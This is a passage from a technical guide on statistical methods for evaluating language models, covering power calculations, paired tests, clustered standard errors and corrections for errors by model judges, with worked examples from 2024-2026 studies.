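Gelman and Carlin recommend design calculations after a study, using an effect size from outside the data. In their example, it comes from research on birth ratios. For a probe, it could be the typical effect of similar prompt changes in earlier, larger studies. Without such a source, the confidence interval for the difference is more useful than any power figure, because it shows which true differences are consistent with the data.

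### Power in language-model research

Few researchers in natural-language processing calculated power before 2020. Card and colleagues examined 97 experiments with human raters from one 2019 conference. Only 24% reported a significance test, and in all the papers they surveyed, they found only one power analysis. The most common design had three raters for each of 100 items. In their simulations, this design usually had too little power unless the systems differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

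They also studied GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests that was then the standard way to compare models. For each test they estimated the minimum detectable improvement over the best model and compared it with the average improvement in papers that claimed a new record:

| Test | Items | Best accuracy | Minimum detectable improvement | Average claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 94.5% | 5.3 points | 1.7 points |
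| MRPC | 1,725 | 92.0% | 1.6 points | 0.6 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 97.2% | 1.0 points | 0.6 points |
| RTE | 3,000 | 91.7% | 1.2 points | 3.9 points |

On WNLI, a new model would have had to correct nearly every remaining error for the test to reliably show that it was better. Card and colleagues suggested retiring or enlarging tests such as MRPC and SST-2. Across 57 claims of improvement, they estimated that 46% of the comparisons had adequate power. This estimate is indirect because most of the papers reported no significance test. Card and colleagues used other published comparisons to predict both the likely improvement and how often two models would agree.

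In their worked example, two models answer the same 500 questions, a test set not much larger than many probes. The models agree on 90% of the questions and truly differ by two points. Power is about 25%, and a statistically significant result overstates the difference by a factor of 1.9. With 2,000 questions, power is nearly 80% and the factor falls to 1.1.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapted the sample-size formula to language models that can answer the same question several times:

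n = (z(α/2) + z(β))² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²

Here n is the number of questions and δ is the difference to detect. Each model has an average score on each question over unlimited repeats, and ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' averages. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each model's answers to one question vary between attempts, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of attempts. If the two models get different questions and answer each one once, the middle bracket equals p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂), which gives the formula derived above.

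In one example, Miller calculates that an evaluation needs 969 questions to detect a three-point difference, and suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. The calculation assumes that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. Miller mistakenly gives ω² as 1/9, but these assumptions give 1/12, so the answer should be about 727 questions.

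Neither number applies to a typical probe. In Miller's example, both models answer the same questions, and the score is the model's exact probability of a correct answer, which removes the random variation between attempts. A single yes-or-no judgment varies much more by chance. At rates near 50%, a probe with different prompts in each condition would need about 4,350 judgments per condition to detect a difference of three percentage points.

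A second example includes that variation. With 198 questions, using ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points by Miller's figures, or from 12.9 to 6.8 with ω² at 1/12. The extra answers help because they average out much of the random variation, but they don't reduce the variation between questions.

Software makes these calculations easy, but the user still has to choose a realistic difference, which is harder. The Python library that Chandrahas published in 2026 has a function that calculates either the number of items needed to detect a given difference or the power for a given number of items. It uses either the normal approximation for two independent rates or a simulation in which some questions are hard for both models. Chandrahas cautions that the setting for this shared difficulty is a simplification, so its results are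 only indicative.

### A 2026 paper with 300 judgments per condition

*Seeing Is Not Enough* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that identify the right evidence in a picture also use it in their answers. The paper compares several prompts on four main types of task and lists 300 judgments for each combination of task and prompt. For questions about how people use objects, accuracy was 37.0% with the default prompt and 39.3% with the best of five prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. It was 32.7% and 30.7% with two versions of the paper's own structured prompt.

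Even if the 300 judgments per condition are independent, these results cannot support conclusions about gaps of two or three points. From a baseline of 37%, the minimum detectable rise is about 11 points. A true rise of three points would be significant in only 12% of studies of this size, and a true rise of two points in 8%. Detecting a three-point rise reliably would take about 4,100 judgments per condition, and a two-point rise about 9,200. The 39.3% is also the highest of five results, and the highest of five would tend to exceed the default even if none of the prompts had any effect.

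But the 300 judgments are not independent, because each set consists of 60 images shown to five models. An image that confuses one model may also confuse the others, so the set may contain less information about new images than 300 separate images would. For one model alone, with 60 judgments per condition, the minimum detectable rise is about 25 points. The same images also appear in every condition, which allows a paired comparison that can be more precise. The calculation for independent samples is therefore a rough guide, and its minimum detectable rise could be too high or too low.

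Dai and colleagues report a paired test for one gap of about this size. On cleaning tasks, with 56 images and five models (280 pairs), one prompt gave 46.4% correct answers and another gave 43.2%. Exactly one of the two answers was correct in 141 pairs, the first prompt's in 75 and the second's in 66, and McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.50. Pairing barely helped, because about 139 such pairs would be expected even if the two prompts' results were unrelated.

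A p-value of 0.50 doesn't show that the two prompts are equally good. With 280 independent judgments per condition and rates near 45%, a study would detect a true three-point difference only about 11% of the time. Dai and colleagues don't claim significance for gaps smaller than about 15 points in unpaired comparisons within one type of task. Their main result exceeds that limit. When they told the models which distinction mattered in each image and how to check it, accuracy on the four main types of task rose by 22 to 53 points over the default prompt.

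## Shared prompts and repeated samples

The calculations so far have mostly treated the 600 judgments in the running example as independent, but in most probes the judgments are related. Researchers usually use the same prompts in both conditions, which can make a difference much easier to detect. They also often collect several responses to each prompt, and 300 judgments can then provide less information than 100 independent ones.

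### Discordant pairs and McNemar's test

Suppose the researcher puts the same 300 prompts to both conditions and judges one response to each. The totals are still 30 and 45 yeses, but every judgment now has a partner. A discordant pair is a prompt on which the two conditions receive opposite judgments. The same totals can come from few discordant pairs or from many:

| Judgments on the same prompt | 20 change to yes, 5 to no | 40 change to yes, 25 to no |
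|---|---|---|
| Yes in both conditions | 25 | 5 |
| Yes only with the new system prompt | 20 | 40 |
| Yes only in the baseline | 5 | 25 |
| No in both conditions | 250 | 230 |

McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs, because a prompt with the same judgment in both conditions is no evidence for a change in either direction. If the new system prompt makes no difference, a discordant pair is as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. Write b for the larger number of changes and c for the smaller. The exact two-sided p-value is twice the probability of c or fewer heads in b + c tosses:

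p = 2 × [C(b + c, 0) + C(b + c, 1) + … + C(b + c, c)]/2^(b + c)

If 20 answers change to yes and 5 change to no, the probability of five or fewer heads in 25 tosses is 0.2%, so p is 0.004. If 40 change to yes and 25 change to no, the probability of 25 or fewer heads in 65 tosses is 4.1%, so p is 0.082. The rates are 10% and 15% in both cases, but only the first result is significant. With these rates, p can be anywhere from 0.00006 (15 changes to yes and none to no) to about 0.1 (45 and 30). A paper that used shared prompts should therefore report the number of changes in each direction as well as the two rates, because readers can't run the right test from the rates alone.

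When every change goes the same way, six discordant pairs are enough for significance (p = 0.031) but five are not (p = 0.063), regardless of the number of prompts. Yang and Wang (2026) report an example in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*. They gave models engineering designs, half of them physically impossible, and asked either for a full set of answers or only whether the design was feasible. Claude Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs when asked only about feasibility but accepted some of them when asked for full answers, so no change could go the other way.

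Gemini 3.8 Flash showed the same pattern on 20 impossible beams. But in two of the full-answer versions it returned no answer to six and seven calls respectively, and Yang and Wang counted these as failures to reject. Six discordant pairs produced this way would be enough for a significant result, so researchers should report how they treat missing responses in a paired analysis.

### How much a shared set of prompts helps

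To find the standard error of a paired difference, score each prompt +1 if it changes to yes, −1 if it changes to no and 0 otherwise. The mean score is the difference between the two rates, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

where n is the number of prompts. With b − c fixed at 15, the standard error depends only on the number of discordant pairs. The power figures below use the normal approximation and assume a true five-point rise with the same share of discordant pairs:

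| | 20 to yes, 5 to no | 40 to yes, 25 to no |
|---|---|---|
| Discordant pairs | 25 | 65 |
| Standard error of the difference | 1.6 points | 2.7 points |
| Power with 300 shared prompts | 85% | 46% |
| Shared prompts needed for 80% power | about 260 | about 680 |

The results in the right-hand column are almost the same as those for two separate sets of prompts, where the standard error was also 2.7 points and the power was 46%. If the two conditions' judgments were unrelated, we would expect about 66 discordant pairs, and this case has 65.

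Each prompt has its own underlying rate in each condition. Miller shows that using the same prompts in both conditions reduces the variance of the difference by twice the covariance of those rates. The random variation between responses remains, because the two conditions don't share it. Sharing prompts therefore helps if some prompts elicit the behaviour more than others and these are largely the same prompts in both conditions. If every prompt has the same 10% chance of a yes, sharing prompts doesn't reduce the variance.

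Sharing prompts can also do slight harm because, as Bowyer and colleagues note, a negative correlation increases the variance. With totals of 30 and 45, the worst case is 75 discordant pairs and a standard error of 2.9 points, against 2.7 for separate prompts, so the researcher risks little by sharing. But she has to analyse the data as pairs. A chi-square test on the totals gives p = 0.064 in both cases and does not detect the clear result in the left-hand column.

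### Intervals for a paired difference

The paired Wald interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 of these standard errors, which gives +1.8 to +8.2 points for 25 discordant pairs and −0.2 to +10.2 for 65. Like the other Wald intervals, it has zero width when the relevant count is zero, in this case the number of discordant pairs. The Bonett-Price interval adds one to the number of changes in each direction and two to the number of prompts, then applies the same formula. It gives +1.6 to +8.3 points for 25 discordant pairs and −0.3 to +10.2 for 65. With no discordant pairs among 300 prompts, it gives −0.9 to +0.9.

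Two recent simulations support different intervals for language models. Bowyer and colleagues simulated pairs of models with correlated answers to between 3 and 100 shared questions. On the smaller sets, the non-Bayesian intervals they tried contained the true difference far too rarely, so they recommend a Bayesian method that allows for the correlation. This method draws 10,000 combinations of a rate for each model and a correlation from the prior, then weights each combination by how well it fits the data.

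Arawjo tested that method against 13 others on sets of 15 to 100 items and prefers Bonett-Price. The differences were small:

| Method | Average coverage of 95% intervals | Lowest coverage in any scenario | False positives | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonett-Price | 97.9% | 91.7% | 1.2% | 20% |
| Bayesian, paired | 97.4% | 89.0% | 2.3% | 24% |
| Bayesian, ignoring the pairs | 99.0% | 90.7% | 0.7% | 15% |

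On these figures, the choice between the top two methods is a matter of preference, since Bonett-Price is safer in its worst case and the Bayesian method detects slightly more real differences. Bowyer and colleagues call the version that ignores the pairs a reasonable and simpler alternative, but it loses more than a third of the paired version's power.

Arawjo also reports that the Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 items, which matters more for a probe with 300 prompts. The cause is probably the computation rather than the Bayesian approach itself, because fewer of the 10,000 random combinations fit the data as the number of items grows. By a rough calculation for the running example with 25 discordant pairs, the 10,000 weighted draws give only about as much information as three ordinary ones, far too few to locate the ends of a 95% interval. Many more draws, or a better way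 of choosing them, should fix this.

For a p-value, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which gives 0.0025 and 0.064 for the two cases. Wilcoxon's rank test was slightly more powerful in the simulations, but its result conflicted with the Bonett-Price interval about three times as often as the mid-p test's did. Fagerland and colleagues had already recommended both the mid-p test and the Bonett-Price interval for paired data in 2014. With 300 shared prompts and rates near 10%, both are easy to compute and avoid the sampling problem.

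### A comparison on 70 shared prompts

Sharing prompts does not make up for having few of them. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) gave three research agents the same 70 management-consulting tasks. They counted a report as acceptable if it passed at least 80% of a list of factual checks and experts rated it highly enough. OpenAI's o3-deep-research had 11 acceptable reports (15.7%), and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nine each (12.9%). McNemar's test gave p-values above 0.79 for every pair of agents.

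Much larger gaps could also have gone undetected. No task had three acceptable reports and only four had two, so o3 and Claude must have differed on 12 to 20 tasks. With that many discordant pairs, the power to detect a true gap of 12 points is between 47% and 69%.

In the same study, a gap of about that size was not significant. Gemini averaged 52.6 and Claude 38.5 on a combined score from 0 to 100, a difference of 14.1 points on that scale (not percentage points of a rate). A report scored zero if experts gave it the lowest mark on any of five criteria, which happened to 29 of Claude's reports and 21 of Gemini's. So many zeros make the score vary widely from task to task. The 22.9-point gap between o3 and Claude was significant even after a Bonferroni correction.

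### Several responses to each prompt

Suppose the researcher has only 30 prompts and collects ten responses to each. She still has 300 judgments in the condition, but they are no longer independent, because a prompt that elicits the behaviour once is likely to elicit it again.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between two judgments on the same prompt in the same condition. It is also the share of a single judgment's variance that comes from differences between prompts:

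ρ = (variance of the prompts' own true rates)/(p(1 − p))

The correlation ρ between samples from the same prompt is 0 if all prompts have the same rate, and 1 if each prompt always gives a yes or always gives a no. At an average rate of 10%, a ρ of 0.3 means the prompts' rates have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. Most prompts then almost never trigger the behaviour, and a few trigger it often.

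To see what this does to the standard error, take the m judgments on one prompt. Their sum has m variances of p(1 − p) each, plus m(m − 1) covariances of ρp(1 − p) each. The total is

mp(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the judgments were independent, the variance would be only mp(1 − p). The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which is how many times larger the variance of the rate is because the judgments are dependent. The number of judgments divided by the design effect is the effective sample size, the number of independent judgments that would be equally informative.

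For ten responses per prompt and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so 300 judgments carry the information of about 81. At a rate of 10%, the half-width of the Wald interval grows from 3.4 to 6.5 points. Other ways of collecting 300 judgments, with the same ρ, compare as follows:

| Prompts × responses | Design effect | Effective sample size | Half-width at a rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
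| 300 × 1 | 1.0 | 300 | 3.4 points |
| 150 × 2 | 1.3 | 231 | 3.9 points |
| 60 × 5 | 2.2 | 136 | 5.0 points |
| 30 × 10 | 3.7 | 81 | 6.5 points |
| 10 × 30 | 9.7 | 31 | 10.6 points |

Prompts written from the same template cause the same problem. If a researcher makes 300 prompts by putting ten names into each of 30 templates, the template replaces the prompt in these formulas, and m is 10. If she also collects three responses to each prompt, the template is still the unit to count, because related responses all share a template.

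Repeated sampling from the same prompts matters most when a probe finds no cases of the behaviour. If 300 independent judgments include no yeses, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is 1%. If the judgments come from ten responses to each of 30 prompts, the set may have missed prompts that trigger the behaviour every time. If one prompt in 20 does so, a random set of 30 contains none of them 21% of the time. In the extreme case where each prompt triggers the behaviour either always or never, the bound depends only on the number of prompts and is close to 10%.

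A ρ of 0.3 is not unusual. Miller compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for related questions, using results from Anthropic's models on three capability tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM has the same mathematics questions in many languages. The last two columns below are calculated from his ratios and the average group size:

| Test | Questions | Groups | Corrected standard error divided by ordinary one | Effective sample size | Implied ρ |
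|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 | 0.5 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 | 0.3 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 | 0.1 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but carries much less information. Miller concludes that the confidence intervals in Meta's Llama 3 report are probably too narrow for reading-comprehension tests, because Meta calculated them without accounting for questions that share a passage.

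### Another response or another prompt

As the number of responses per prompt, m, grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of prompts divided by ρ. Thirty prompts with a ρ of 0.3 are therefore equivalent to at most 100 independent judgments. Going from 10 to 20 responses per prompt doubles the work but raises the effective sample size only from 81 to 90. Adding 30 new prompts with 10 responses each takes the same work and raises it to 162.

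The first few repeats reduce the variance more than later ones. In an example from Miller, where the prompts' rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100% (so ρ is one third), taking two responses per prompt instead of one cuts the variance by a third. Four responses cut it by half and six by five ninths, and no number of responses can cut it by more than two thirds.

If new prompts cost nothing to write, one response to each is the best use of 300 judgments. But a good prompt may need an expert's time, while a response costs very little. If writing a prompt costs C times as much as collecting and judging a response, the most efficient number of responses per prompt is

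√(C × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

With a ρ of 0.3 and a prompt that costs 20 times as much as a response, this gives about seven.

Miller advises against setting the model's temperature to zero to get around the problem, unless the researcher wants to study the model at that setting. Temperature controls how much randomness the software allows in choosing each fragment of text, and at zero the model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt. In his example, the prompts' own rates are again spread evenly between 0% and 100%. At temperature zero, each rate becomes either 0% or 100%, which triples the variance between prompts. Extra responses to the same prompt then add no information, and the choice of prompts matters more. The average can also shift, and in a second example it rises from 67% to 75%.

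### These prompts, or prompts of this kind

A rate from 30 prompts can support a claim about those prompts or about prompts of that kind. For the first claim, only the responses vary by chance, so the variance is (1 − ρ)p(1 − p)/300 and the half-width is 2.8 points. For the second, the choice of prompts adds variance, and the half-width is 6.5 points. The ordinary binomial formula gives 3.4 points, which is too wide for the first claim and too narrow for the second.

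The narrower claim is useful to a developer who reruns a fixed set of prompts after every update to check whether the model has changed on that set. The statement that a model "flatters users in 10% of conversations" is the broader claim and needs the wider interval.

Comparisons suffer less from repeated responses if the two conditions share their prompts. Take rates of 10% and 15%, 30 prompts and ten responses to each in both conditions, with a ρ of 0.3:

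- **Different prompts in each condition.** The standard error of the difference is 5.2 points, nearly twice the 2.7 points for 300 separate prompts per condition.
- **Shared prompts, with about the same rise on all of them.** Differences between the prompts cancel out, and the standard error is about 2.3 points.
- **Shared prompts, with a rise that varies between them.** If the rise has a standard deviation of ten points across prompts, the standard error is about 2.9 points for a claim about prompts of this kind.

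The researcher calculates each prompt's rate in both conditions, subtracts one from the other and treats the 30 differences as her data. She shouldn't match each prompt's first response in one condition with its first in the other, and so on, then run McNemar's test on the 300 pairs. The matching would be arbitrary, and the ten pairs from each prompt wouldn't be independent.

### Clustered standard errors

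The design effect requires a value for ρ, but a clustered standard error allows for the correlation without one. For each cluster (a prompt or template with all its judgments), the researcher adds up the differences between the judgments and the overall rate, then squares the sum. She adds these squares together, takes the square root and divides by the total number of judgments. If judgments on the same prompt tend to agree, their differences add up instead of cancelling, which makes the standard error larger. Miller writes the square of this standard error as the square of the ordinary one plus a term for every pair of judgments in the same cluster.

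With equal numbers of responses there is a simpler route to almost the same answer, which is to treat the prompts' observed rates as the data. Suppose the 30 yeses come from 30 prompts as follows:

1. One prompt has eight yeses in ten responses, two have five, 12 have one and 15 have none.
2. The observed rates are therefore 80%, 50%, 10% and 0%, with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 18.2 points.
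3. Dividing by √30 gives a standard error of 3.3 points, almost twice the binomial formula's 1.7.
4. The half-width is 1.96 × 3.3 = 6.5 points.

This estimate depends on 30 numbers, and mostly on three of them. Without the prompt that had eight yeses, the rate would be 7.6% and the standard error 2.4 points. A set that happens to lack the rare prompts that produce many yeses therefore gives a rate that is too low and a standard error that is too small. The Wald interval has the same problem for rare behaviours.

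Even without such lopsided rates, 1.96 is too small a multiplier when there are few clusters, because the standard deviation between them is uncertain. The right multiplier comes from the t distribution and is 2.05 for 30 clusters, 2.26 for ten and 2.78 for five. If the clusters' rates follow a bell curve, 95% intervals calculated with 1.96 contain the true rate about 92% of the time with ten clusters and 88% with five. Rates of rare behaviours don't follow a bell curve, so coverage can be lower for them.

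Anglin's simulations, with several texts by each writer, support the same conclusion. Intervals calculated by formula were accurate only after she adjusted both the effective sample size and the multiplier. For the running example, the Wilson formula with an effective sample size of 81 and a multiplier of 2.05 gives an interval of 5.0% to 18.9%, compared with 7.1% to 13.9% for 300 independent judgments. Anglin also tested two kinds of bootstrap. When each writer had written a moderate number of texts, resampling the writers and then the texts within each writer was more accurate than resampling writers alone. When each had written only a few, the two-stage method gave intervals that were too wide.

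Bowyer and colleagues tested clustered standard errors on at most 100 questions and found that the intervals contained the true rate too rarely. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. The test was hard because the simulation settings imply an average ρ of about 0.6. The Bayesian model also had the advantage of assuming the same distributions that produced the data, as in their other experiments. The result is a good reason to distrust clustered standard errors from a few prompts, but it is weak evidence about 300 prompts with two responses each.

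### Statistical models of prompts and responses

A further option is to model the prompts explicitly. The standard choice for yes-or-no data is a mixed-effects logistic regression:

log odds of a yes = baseline level + effect of the condition + effect of the prompt

The prompt effects follow a normal distribution with mean zero, and the software estimates its standard deviation along with the other terms. A single model can then use all the judgments, even if some prompts have more responses than others. It can also include other influences, such as the template or the judge, and support both kinds of claim, because it separates variation between prompts from variation between responses to the same prompt.

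If the prompt effects have a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale and the average rate is 10%, ρ is about 0.3, as in the example above, but the median prompt has a rate of only about 3%. The statistical model's estimated effect of the condition is the change in odds for a given prompt. To get the change in the average rate, the researcher has to average the model's predictions over all prompts.

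Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) apply statistical models to evaluation data in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a conference paper with the same title as NIST's report AI 800-3. According to Arawjo, they consider only yes-or-no data and caution that very small benchmarks limit the usefulness of any frequentist method. The caution applies to a probe with 30 prompts, because so few prompts give little information about how prompts vary. A statistical model therefore relies on an assumption about the shape of the distribution, which 30 prompts are too few to check.

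### Per-trial and clustered intervals in one study

A large study from 2026 shows how much clustering can matter outside a simulation. Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, played recorded sentences to four models along with a transcript in which one detail was wrong, told them to trust the recording, and counted how often they followed the transcript instead. There were 57,602 trials in eight languages, with recordings from 20,444 speakers. Billa computed Wilson intervals, which treat every trial as independent, and bootstrap intervals that resample whole speakers. The per-trial half-widths below are recalculated from the rates:

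| Model | Followed the transcript | Per-trial half-width | Clustered half-width | Implied design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.6% | 0.3 points | 0.9 points | about 9 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.3 points | 0.9 points | about 6 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 63.2% | 0.4 points | 0.7 points | about 3 |
| Ultravox | 48.8% | 0.4 points | 0.6 points | about 2 |

Speakers contributed 2.8 trials on average. If all had contributed equally, the design effect could not have exceeded 2.8, but it was much larger for two of the four models, so some speakers must have supplied far more trials than others. Estimating the design effect by dividing the number of judgments by the number of clusters would have badly understated it for those two models.

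The models heard the same recordings, but their design effects differ widely. One likely reason is that language affects some models more than others. Gemini followed the transcript in 8% of English trials and 32% of Chinese trials, while Ultravox ranged only from 39% to 58% across the eight languages. Each speaker's trials are presumably all in one language, so if a model's rate depends heavily on language, its responses will also be highly correlated within speakers.

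Resampling speakers may still miss some of the dependence between trials, since about 4,400 trials repeat a sentence and type of alteration with a different speaker. This does not put Billa's ranking of the models in doubt, because even the closest two are 6.6 points apart. In a probe with 300 judgments and similar rates, the half-width of the per-trial confidence interval would be four to six points, and a design effect of 9 would triple it.

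## Errors made by the judge

The calculations so far have treated every judgment as correct. Judges make mistakes, and collecting more judgments doesn't remove the bias these cause. If the judge errs equally often in both conditions, a real difference looks smaller than it is. If it errs more often in one, a difference can appear even though the model behaves the same in both.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the judged rate

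A yes-or-no judge's sensitivity is how often it marks yes when a response has the behaviour, and its specificity is how often it marks no when a response doesn't. Measuring either requires a standard of truth, usually the verdict of careful human readers.

If p is the true rate, the judge's yeses come from two groups of responses:

judged rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms in p gives

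judged rate = (1 − specificity) + J × p, where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J, known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are independent of the truth.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so that J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is 0.85. At a true rate of 10%, 30 of 300 responses show the behaviour. On average, the judge marks yes on 27 of these and on 13.5 of the other 270. The judged rate is therefore 40.5 out of 300, or 13.5%, and a third of the yeses are false. At a true rate of 15%, the judged rate is 17.75%. The false yeses mostly cancel when we subtract one judged rate from the other, but the true difference of 5 points is multiplied by J and shrinks to 4.25.

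With 300 judgments per condition, the judge's errors reduce power from 46% to 30%, because they shrink the gap between conditions and move the judged rates closer to 50%, where rates vary more by chance. Reaching 80% power would take about 1,140 judgments per condition instead of 685, and the minimum detectable rise from 10% grows from 7.9 points to 10.2.

The judge's errors also bias estimates of a single rate. With this judge and a true rate of 10%, the 95% Wilson interval from 300 judgments contains the true rate only about half the time. With 1,200 judgments, it contains the true rate about 3% of the time, because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

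For rare behaviours, specificity matters most. At a true rate of 1%, this judge would report 5.9%, and about 85% of the yeses would be false. When the judge finds no yeses, sensitivity matters instead. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 1% on the judged rate. Dividing that by the sensitivity gives the bound on the true rate, which is 1.1% at a sensitivity of 90% but 2% at 50%.

### Errors that differ between conditions

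Suppose the new system prompt leaves the true rate at 10% but makes responses harder to judge, so the judge's specificity falls from 95% to 92%. The judged rate is then 13.5% with the baseline prompt and 16.2% with the new one, a false gap of 2.7 points. A three-point fall in sensitivity would lower the judged rate by only 0.3 points, because only a tenth of the responses have the behaviour.

More judgments make the false gap look more certain:

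| Judgments per condition | Typical 95% interval for the gap | Probability of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | −3.0 to +8.4 points | 15% |
| 1,200 | −0.1 to +5.5 points | 46% |
| 4,800 | +1.3 to +4.1 points | 96% |

The standard error measures only how much the judged rates would vary if the study were repeated with the same judge, which would make the same mistakes. Using the same prompts in both conditions doesn't remove these mistakes either. The mistakes can also hide a real change. If the judge's specificity were 92% in the baseline and 95% under the new prompt, a true rise from 10% to 15% would appear as a rise of only 1.6 points.

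A change to the system prompt can easily change the judge's error rate by accident. Arawjo lists known biases of language-model judges towards longer responses, confident responses, responses in a certain position and the judge's own output. A system prompt that asks for thorough answers tends to make them longer, and one that asks for decisive answers tends to make them more confident. If the judge tends to mark long answers as flattering, the first prompt will seem to increase flattery.

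*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a large difference of this kind. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and Mistral Large judged whether each answer was correct. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's verdicts made it look 12.7 points less accurate (95% interval for the difference, −17.3 to −7.9).

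### The Rogan-Gladen estimate

Anyone who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can solve the equation above for the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests:

estimated true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1)/J

Suppose the 30 and 45 yeses in the running example came from the judge described above.

1. In the baseline, the judged rate is 10%. Subtracting the 5% false-yes rate leaves 5%.
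2. Dividing by 0.85 gives an estimated true rate of 5.9%.
3. The same steps turn 15% into 11.8% for the changed condition.
4. The estimated difference is 5.9 points instead of 5.0.

If sensitivity and specificity are known and equal in both conditions, the standard error of the difference is also divided by 0.85, so the p-value doesn't change. The correction fixes the size of the estimate but can't recover the power lost to the judge's errors.

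In practice the researcher has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from responses that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate as

[p̂(1 − p̂)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁]/J²

Here p̂ is the judged rate, n is the number of judgments and θ is the corrected rate. The specificity, q₀, is estimated from m₀ responses without the behaviour, and the sensitivity, q₁, from m₁ responses with it. For the baseline, the standard error is 2.0 points if specificity and sensitivity are known exactly, and 3.2 points if they are estimated from 100 labelled responses of each kind. At low rates, uncertainty about specificity matters most, so most of the labels should go to responses without the behaviour. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for the best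 split. Here that split is about six to one, which lowers the standard error to 2.8 points.

In simulations with 1,000 judgments and 200 labels, the corrected interval's coverage stayed close to 95% across 21 true rates, each tested with 10,000 data sets. The uncorrected interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few rates where the judge's two kinds of error cancel.

But someone who has human labels could also just average them. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches for the same number of labels, assuming that the judge could score unlimited responses at no cost. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the human average had the lower variance for all seven judges tested. On the easier AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have the lower variance. Having only 300 judgments makes the corrected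 estimate less precise. For the judge in the running example and a true rate of 10%, the variance formula gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate a lower variance than the human average only with fewer than about 34 randomly chosen labels, and both estimates are very rough with so few.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a correction that uses the human labels directly. A person labels a randomly chosen subset of the responses, and the gap between the human rate and the judge's rate in that subset estimates the judge's bias:

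estimated rate = judge's rate on all responses + (human rate − judge's rate on the subset)

An example for the changed condition:

1. The judge marks yes on 45 of 300 responses, or 15%.
2. A person labels 100 of the 300, chosen at random, and marks yes on 12. The judge had marked yes on 16 of these.
3. The judge's rate is four points too high in the subset, so the estimate is 15 − 4 = 11%.

The standard error depends on how often the judge and the person disagree. If they disagree on six responses (five false yeses and one miss), the standard error is about 2.7 points, compared with 3.2 for the 100 human labels alone.

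A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, λ:

estimated rate = human rate on the subset + λ × (judge's rate on all responses − judge's rate on the subset)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best weight is the covariance between human and judge labels divided by the variance of the judge's labels. In the example this weight is 0.68, which moves the estimate to 11.3% and lowers the standard error to about 2.5 percentage points.

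If the researcher labels a random subset of responses in each condition, she can estimate the judge's bias in that condition and correct for it. The comparison is then unbiased even if the judge errs more in one condition. The subsets must be random because labelling only the responses that are quickest to read would measure the judge's bias on those responses alone.

### Reusing labels across conditions

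Measuring the judge's errors once and reusing the result on new data reduces the number of labels needed. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen estimate allows this even when the true rate differs between the labelled set and the new data, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference becomes biased under the same conditions.

That proviso often fails between conditions. In the example where specificity drops to 92%, a correction that uses 95% for both conditions divides the false gap of 2.7 points by 0.85 and makes it 3.2. With a worse judge, the enlargement is greater. Fiedler compared the methods on mathematics and biology questions with the same two models. These are the results with Mistral Large as judge, as Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points:

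| Method | Mathematics (true difference +0.3) | Biology (true difference +4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared labels | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

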